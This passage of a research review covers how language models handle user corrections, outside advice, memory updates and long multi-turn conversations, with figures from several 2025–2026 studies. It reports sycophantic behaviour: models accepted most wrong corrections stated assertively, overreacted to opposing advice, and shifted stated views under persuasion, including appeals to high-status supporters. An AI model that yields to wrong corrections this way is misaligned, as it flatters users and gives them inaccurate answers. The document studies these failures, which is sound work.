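More surprisingly, the most persuasive form was "The answer should be C", which offers no reason. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive tone. The models may also have treated the sentence as an instruction, or as coming from someone who had the answer key. They accepted 93% of right corrections in this form and 76% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

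The quality of the argument had some effect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides of 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. When the model changed its answer, the correction scored 0.89 points higher than the original on average. When it kept its answer, the original scored 2.58 points higher.

### Sticking to a visible answer

Neither experiment compares the models with the Bayesian standard directly, because nobody knows how reliable the imaginary user was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues solved this problem by stating the reliability in the prompt (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025). They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer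 they did not disclose. They had invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

The experiment also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. In half of the trials, "xx" replaced that answer. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice served as a baseline for how often resampling alone changes an answer. The published averages imply that about 12% of answers changed in these trials. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, no answers changed.

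Opposing advice made Gemma change 85.0% of its answers when it could not see them and 39.2% when it could. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model. This agrees with the self-attribution finding in *Who Flips?*. In both experiments, the same text influenced the model more when it was attributed to the model itself, whether it supported or opposed the first answer.

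Simple copying does not explain this. In a task that involved choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers, so it was taking the question into account. But it kept about a quarter of the planted errors, even though it could do the task perfectly.

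To find the ideal response to the advice, Kumaran and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to Gemma's own confidence, which they read from the probabilities of the answer letters. If Gemma gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

An ideal reasoner would be less confident but keep the answer. In a two-way choice, it should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma, when its first answer was hidden, switched far more readily:

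| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, overturned most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.1 times.

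In an ordinary chat the first answer is visible, and the model's tendencies to overvalue its own answer and to overreact to criticism have opposite effects on its confidence. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. A model's confidence can thus be fairly close to the right level even though it makes both errors. If one error weakens, for example because the transcript no longer includes the first answer, the other distorts the model's confidence more.

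GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. All of these models are now old, and the advice came from a fictitious model, not from the user. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain their results, because a sycophantic model should also overvalue advice that agrees with it. Atwell and colleagues have since analysed sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating in *BASIL* (2026).

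### Making use of right feedback

Models also fail to benefit from correct feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again with the full history in its context. The feedback took one of three forms: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an analysis the model itself wrote after seeing the right answer, or an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the right answer and any worked solution. The researchers masked the final answer wherever it appeared, so the feedback was closer to a teacher's hints than to a user stating the answer.

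Better feedback raised accuracy. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems when it received the analysis from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But no model reached its target, the accuracy it would have achieved by using all the sound feedback it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on the GPQA science questions.

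On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options round after round instead of eliminating those already marked wrong. When told simply that its answer was wrong, Llama-4-Maverick reached only about 86% accuracy on GPQA in ten rounds, although trying a different option each time would have reached 100% within four.

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes:

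- Confidence did not matter. Models that assigned high probabilities to the words of their first answers were no less likely to reach the right answer in the end.
- Familiarity did not matter either. Llama-3.3 was no more stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- The number of reasoning steps in a problem had little effect.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone were not to blame.

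The result for confidence seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma changed its mind less often when it was confident, but the two experiments measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answer letters with the rate of switching. Jiang and colleagues compared the average probability of all the words in a worked solution with final accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model switches because it may switch readily from one wrong answer to another.

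Raising the temperature each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining failures. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. "Resistance" may be too strong a word, because the category includes models that accept a hint and then make an algebra mistake as well as models that ignore the hint. This would reconcile the result with that of Kim and Khashabi, whose models accepted 93% of right answers that a user simply stated, since a model can repeat a stated answer without the skill needed to repair a proof.

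A newer experiment has more favourable results than *Feedback Friction* and includes a control that the earlier paper lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good replies to 500 difficult requests. For example, they swapped cause and effect, or removed the condition from a command so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each reply, once with feedback about the error and once with only a request to improve it. They did the same with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained.

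| Errors fixed | Request to improve only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, but it helped the weaker one more. The first column alone could make the effect look larger than it is. Gemini fixed 95.6% of the planted errors after feedback, but it would have fixed most of them if asked only for a better version. The figures for real conversations are less reliable. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24).

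Automatic judges caused a second problem. When only the revision with feedback had fixed a planted error, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked it over Gemini 3 Flash's failed revision in just 54.6% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier research underrated user feedback for this reason. A study that relies on such a judge may miss many corrections that worked. However, all the feedback on planted errors was right, so this experiment also measures only one of the two error rates.

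### Supplied text and trained knowledge

A correction adds text to the context that can conflict with what the model learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a general preference for the context over training explains why Gemma kept answers that were visible to it. They invented cities with random four-letter names and put 400 of them, with their latitudes, into the prompt, so the model had to rely entirely on the text. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The difference was about as large as with real cities, so Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer does not depend on a conflict between the text and its training.

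They also considered the opposite possibility, that a model would resist advice that contradicts its trained knowledge. Gemma instead overreacted to such advice. However, Jiang and colleagues cite *ClashEval* (2024) among studies suggesting that models may struggle to accept new information that conflicts with what they have learned.

In one task, models had to multiply two five-digit numbers as if the digits were in base 16, where the familiar results no longer hold. Both Claude models reached nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary multiplication after feedback, but no model exceeded 20% on the base-16 version, even after ten rounds. The models' habits from ordinary arithmetic may have overridden the rule they were given. However, base-16 multiplication is also harder, and GPT-4.1 mini gave worse feedback on it, so the low scores don't establish that habit was the cause.

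Under the Bayesian standard, whether the model should favour the user's text or its own weights depends on the case. The model can check a user's correction to a multiplication, but a user who says that a shop has moved may be reporting something that happened after the model's training. In that case, the model's high probability for the old address is mostly evidence of where the shop used to be, and a single sentence from the user should often be enough to overturn it.

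### How long a correction lasts

If the chatbot accepts a correction, both the correction and the wrong answer stay in the context for later turns, unless the user edits the conversation or the software shortens it. Regenerating the original reply leaves the correction out, because the correction came after that reply.

In a new chat without a memory feature, the model is as likely to give the old answer as it was before the correction, even if it thanked the user for it. A developer may later train a new model on users' corrections, which would carry them over to everyone, but this requires separating errors from preferences. For example, a person who receives a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not pointing out a mistake. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, a language model classified only 47.9% of the critical feedback as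 something that should apply to all users.

A memory feature can carry a correction into later chats by storing it as a note. The software then has to retrieve the note at the right moment, and the model has to prefer it to older notes that contradict it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests a hard version of this problem, in which the user never says that anything has changed. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. In another, someone who lived in Seattle talks about setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

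The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each case comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for the week, and mentions neither. These are some of the scores:

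| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Task that needs the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

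Even models that recognised the change when asked about it often went along with a question that ignored it. The benchmark may be too strict here. If a user asks for a maintenance plan because they cycle every day, that is recent evidence that they are cycling again, and the Bayesian standard should give it some weight. The most sensible reply would probably mention the broken leg and ask whether they are cycling again. The lower scores on the practical task are harder to excuse, because nothing in those questions suggests that the old fact still holds.

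LightMem, one of five existing memory systems in the test, found the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. When new information contradicted an old note, the system usually retrieved that note, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes for an update. Both versions stayed in storage, and the old one ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions.

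CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks for outdated notes when new information comes in, without waiting for a question. It marks old notes as stale and looks for others that the change might affect. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The same researchers created the benchmark, and although they fixed the prototype's categories before the evaluation, it may do less well on other kinds of changes.

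An explicit correction ought to be easier to handle than these cases, because it identifies the wrong fact. *STALE* deliberately excludes such corrections, so its scores do not measure how often a memory feature would lose one. The failure it found in LightMem could still affect them. If the software stores "the user lives in Portland" without removing "the user lives in Seattle", a later chat may use either note, and the user may have to repeat the correction.

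## How a longer conversation changes later answers

By the tenth message of a conversation, a chatbot's context may have gained thousands of words, many of them written by the model itself. This text can change later answers in several ways. Its length alone may make it harder for the model to use the relevant part. The model may build on an early guess about something the user had not yet mentioned, or repeat an earlier error. Arguments and documents in the conversation may also shift the views the model states. The user sees only that the answer is different or worse, so finding the cause takes experiments that change one part of the history at a time.

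### A task revealed in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split tasks that fit in one message across several messages. In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other facts follow one at a time, with the melting last. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours. The melting cuts Jay's output to 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

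GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. The final set had 600 tasks of six kinds. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and wording it to fit the conversation. The researchers didn't tell the tested model that more information would follow. It could answer or ask a question at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

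Fifteen models took part, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3. Each did every task ten times in each format at temperature 1, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, the models also received all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. GPT-4.1 got these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
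|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the pieces came one per turn. The average loss was 39% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 30.5. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%. Those figures must come from a narrower average, because no model scored 90 across all six kinds of task, even with the original message.

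When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the splitting itself lost little information. The researchers had partly ensured this by discarding any split that lowered the score by more than a fifth in a trial run, which was sensible because they wanted to test the effect of the conversation rather than of bad splits.

The 39% figure may understate the problem. On tasks with a right answer, a model in a split conversation could make several attempts, stopping when one matched the answer key. The same kind of rule inflated early results on self-correction. Real users may also leave out facts that the simulated user always supplied eventually. On the other hand, few people reveal a task in such small pieces, and all fifteen models are now old.

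### The best and worst conversations

Because each model did each task ten times, Laban and Hayashi could check whether it had lost the ability to do a task or had merely become less likely to succeed. For the ten scores S on one task, they define

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

A is the aptitude, roughly the score in a good conversation, and U is the unreliability, the gap between a good conversation and a bad one. They average both over the tasks. Here is a small example, adapted from theirs, with ten tasks and ten conversations per task:

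| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message: nine tasks always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: six tasks always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split: nine tasks solved six or seven times out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The two split cases have the same average, but in the last one the model can still solve nine of the tasks but often doesn't. The real results were closer to that case. Compared with the original messages, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, scores from good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points.

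The doubling exaggerates the change, because these measures react strongly to small differences in success rate on pass/fail tasks. A task that the model solves two to eight times out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If a model's chance of success drops from 95% to 80% on every task, its aptitude stays at 100, while its unreliability rises from about 12 to about 65. Still, when a model gives a wrong answer late in a conversation, it could usually have produced the right one, and another run of the same conversation might well have done so.

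Lowering the temperature helped much less in split conversations than it does with a single question. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0 when it received the original message. In split conversations with a simulated user at temperature 1, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. Even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, unreliability was still about 30 points. Rounding on the server can change one token in an early reply, which may lead the user to reveal a different piece next, and the two conversations then differ more with every turn.

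### Early guesses

Several results suggest that length is not the main reason for these losses. When the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became much less reliable with two pieces, a conversation of only two turns, and more pieces made little further difference.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received all ten sentences together. Each new piece only added sentences to translate, without changing the earlier ones, whereas a new piece in the snowball problem makes the earlier answer wrong.

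On the programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. This does not prove that waiting helped, since models may answer early more often on some problems than on others. But in split conversations, even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the original message, which suggests that the models patched code from their earlier attempts when they should have started again.

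Repeating the user's information shows how much harm the old replies do. In one variant, the simulated user ended the conversation with a message that restated every piece. In another, every message restated all the pieces so far. These are average scores on four kinds of task:

| | Original message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Same, with a final restatement | Same, with a restatement every turn |
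|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

A final message that restates everything contains the same information as the single message that scored 90.9. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, even though it had earlier chances to get the answer right. The main difference is the conversation before the restatement, including the model's own failed attempts.

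The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39% of their scores, about as much as the other models. Their replies were also a third longer on average. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as part of the user's request.

Length may matter more in the summary task, where the user supplies new documents at every turn and the context grows to tens of thousands of tokens. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries pointed to documents from that turn and only 8% to those from the second or third. The models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation, as they are known to do with the middle of a long text.

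### Length and repeated errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations of the same length with different numbers of errors to separate the effect of length from that of repeated errors. The task is very simple and needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

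If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, its chance of having made no error falls to s after this many turns:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, became less accurate as the conversation went on. It was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. The turn-by-turn results confirmed the decline in accuracy.

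The researchers then wrote the history themselves and chose what share of the model's earlier answers would be wrong. When none were wrong, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the conversation's length. The smaller models did become less accurate, but much larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100.

The large models also made more mistakes at turn 100 as the number of planted errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the way models learn to predict text. Training teaches a model to continue a text the way it began, and a transcript full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why size did not help.

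In this task, reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove it, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why a history of wrong answers did not lower their accuracy. Deleting the earlier history also reduced the effect in models without reasoning.

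The difference between the tasks can explain why this result seems to conflict with those for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on split tasks. The adding task gives the model everything it needs from the start, so a model that works out each turn from scratch can ignore its old mistakes. In a split conversation, the model has to combine facts from several turns, and it may mistake a guess in one of its own replies for one of those facts. The experiment therefore shows that one family of reasoning models can ignore its old errors on a simple task, but not that reasoning models generally do so in less tidy conversations.

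### Errors carried over in real conversations

Huang and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the same problem in 150 real chats. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the users' messages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply had wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), and 39% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. The problem occurred even though GPT-5.2 was reasoning at its medium setting.

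The most common fault was continuing in the style or direction of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. The next most common were reusing faulty or outdated code and repeating a false statement. In one example from the study, a user asked for a program that plots data with the UMAP method and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a UMAP setting from its old reply into the new program, which introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when the old reply was not in its context.

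To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia text or random computer code of the same length. They then had GPT-5.2 answer again at the points where the judge had found the three main kinds of fault, and all 96 faults disappeared.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. A model cannot repeat a false statement that is no longer in its context, so for two of the three faults the outcome is almost true by definition. The researchers also regenerated only replies that had gone wrong, and some of these would have come out right with the original history too. Regenerating them with that history as well would have shown how many. Still, a fault caused only by the amount of text should have survived in some of the 96 cases.

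One of GPT-5.2's new replies contained an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. That text had appeared under the assistant's label, but GPT-5.2 had written none of it. In the experiments on corrections, text also influenced a model more when it was attributed to that model.

Huang and colleagues also repeated part of the split-task experiment, using its 103 maths problems. When the model saw the full history, its scores were similar to those reported by Laban and Hayashi. When the researchers replaced the model's past replies with a placeholder, scores partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had invented a detail when it had the full history and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

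### Harder questions later on

Scores can also fall over a conversation because users ask their harder questions later. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 of these exchanges in order, with the full conversation history each time. GPT-4o scored each reply 0, 50 or 100 by comparing it with the physician's.

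All five models scored lower on the third question than on the first. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' and asked again, to see how much of the drop came from the models' own errors.

| Model | First question | Third question, after the model's own replies | Third question, after the physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
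| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Replacing the models' earlier replies with physicians' replies raised Claude Haiku's scores a little, made no clear difference to Gemini's and lowered those of the other three models. If the models' own errors had caused the fall in scores, the replacement should have reversed it. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the fall came from harder questions. Some were harder because the physician's reply was difficult to match. For example, patients sometimes just write back to thank the doctor, who then adds a warning that the model is expected to give too. The physicians' replies were also much shorter than the models', averaging 62 words against 386 for GPT-5, so the replacement may have removed useful information along with the errors.

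The paper also reports that errors come in runs. After a wrong reply, GPT-5's next reply was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. The researchers describe this as errors compounding, but differences between patients could produce the same pattern. For example, if 80% of conversations were easy, with a 2% chance of a wrong reply at each turn, and 20% were hard, with a 45% chance, a wrong reply would mean the conversation was probably hard. Even if no error affected the next reply, that reply would be wrong 38.5% of the time after a wrong one and 7.3% after a correct one, close to the rates reported for GPT-5.

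Every turn in such a test has a new question, so a falling score does not show that any answer changed. The split-task experiments avoid this problem by comparing the same task in different formats, and the adding task avoids it by making every turn equally hard.

### Views that shift after discussion or reading

Many users discuss moral or political questions with a chatbot, and there is no answer key for judging whether a changed answer to these questions is better or worse. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the same question again with the whole task still in the context.

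In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, which the researchers had chosen because one model accepted them and another refused. For the other two activities, the questions were 51 political ones from surveys, on subjects such as gun control. The models either read long political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic on the web. This is how often the stated view changed:

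| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The paper's main text does not describe a test in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. The percentages therefore appear to include the resampling baseline, which is the share of answers that would change just from asking again. The researchers ran the debates and persuasion with three random seeds, but averaging over seeds does not remove this baseline.

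When there are only two possible answers, a new draw changes the answer at most 50% of the time on average. New draws alone therefore cannot account for GPT-5's 72.7% after persuasion. They could explain its 54.7% after debate only if the model had been almost evenly split on nearly every question and chance had then pushed the rate slightly above 50%. They could account for much of the 24% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, particularly because the researchers had picked safety requests on which models disagree.

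For the political questions, web research provides a rough control, because the changes measured after it include any that came from new draws. GPT-5's rate was 1.7% after research and 13.5% after reading, so nearly all of the change after reading is probably a real effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the two rates differ by only about 2 points, so its result may be mostly noise. The direction of the changes is further evidence that reading has an effect. Conservative texts moved the models' answers towards conservative positions and progressive texts towards progressive ones, whereas changes from new draws would not depend on the politics of the text.

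The models also acted differently afterwards. In tasks where the choice of a software tool implied a view, GPT-5's choice changed 40.6% of the time after the debates. In the persuasion task, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on.

A model that changes its view after hearing an argument has not necessarily done anything wrong. As with corrections, a good argument should change its view. It is more worrying that GPT-5 responded so similarly to very different kinds of persuasion. Its stated view changed 72.7% of the time when the other model offered relevant information and 64.4% of the time when that model pointed to the support of high-status people, a smaller difference than one would hope.

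The reading results are harder to defend. A political book may contain good arguments about some of the survey questions, so the researchers blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. In a test with a selection of conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 closest sentences removed. The researchers conclude that the text's general tone matters more than its specific information. However, a long book may still contain many relevant passages after losing 200 sentences, and in the same test Grok 4 also changed its view in 90% of cases when it read only those 200.

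A fairer test of whether arguments change the model's view would start the same model on each side of a question and show it the same arguments for both sides. If it ended with the same view from either start, the arguments would be a good explanation. If it always moved away from its starting view, it would be yielding to opposition. In either case, two users who ask the same question after different conversations may get opposite opinions, which matters to them whether or not the model holds any opinion.

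### Restarting, branching and condensing

A user whose conversation has gone wrong can start a new one, go back to an earlier message and continue from there, or replace the old conversation with a summary. All three remove text from the context. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then starting a new conversation with the result.

The best evidence for starting a new conversation is a test in which GPT-4o did much better when all the information arrived in a fresh conversation than when it was restated at the end of the old one. But the fresh message in that test was a clean list of the information. A chatbot's own summary of a confused conversation may repeat a wrong assumption, so the user should read the summary before using it.

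Restarting a conversation also generates a new random answer, and people tend to restart after a bad one, so a single improvement is weak evidence that the old history caused the bad answer. The average scores in the experiments avoid this problem because the researchers compared all the conversations of each kind, not only the failures.

For real conversations, Huang and colleagues tested several ways of cutting the history. They took 350 chats of five to ten rounds and had four models, including GPT-5.2, reply to each message after the first. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one that the same model had written from the full history. An author who checked 80 of these verdicts on quality agreed with 74. The table shows for how many of the four models the shorter history was about as good as the full one or better:

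| What the model received besides the new message | Quality of the reply | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as good" here allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals, so some of the shortened histories may have been noticeably worse. Summaries did best overall and often beat the full history. They also shortened the new replies by about a quarter, because the models repeated themselves less.

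Short histories worked so well partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages in these chats made sense on their own. Others needed an earlier reply. For example, one user wrote that the second reference in a list was not working, and a model given only the user's messages cannot identify that reference. The medical test also suggests that a model's own earlier replies can help, since three of the five models did better with those in the context than with the physicians' replies.

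Software could make this choice for the user. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide, message by message, whether GPT-5.2 should see its past replies. Using the classifier kept over 99% of the performance of the full history, but reduced token use by only 13%. They also cite ERGO, a 2025 system that rewrites the user's messages into one prompt when a conversation seems to be going wrong. ERGO did better than the full history on maths and programming tasks split across several messages, but its developers tested it only on artificial conversations.

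The evidence for going back and branching is less direct, because none of these studies had people edit an earlier message. In most chat products, editing a message removes everything after it from the context, including any wrong attempt and the argument that followed. This resembles the experiments that deleted or replaced old replies, and it keeps the earlier part of the conversation, which a restart would lose. When a task's requirements fit in one message, the evidence most strongly supports putting them all in a new conversation. If the next question depends on an earlier good reply, branching just after that reply is probably better.
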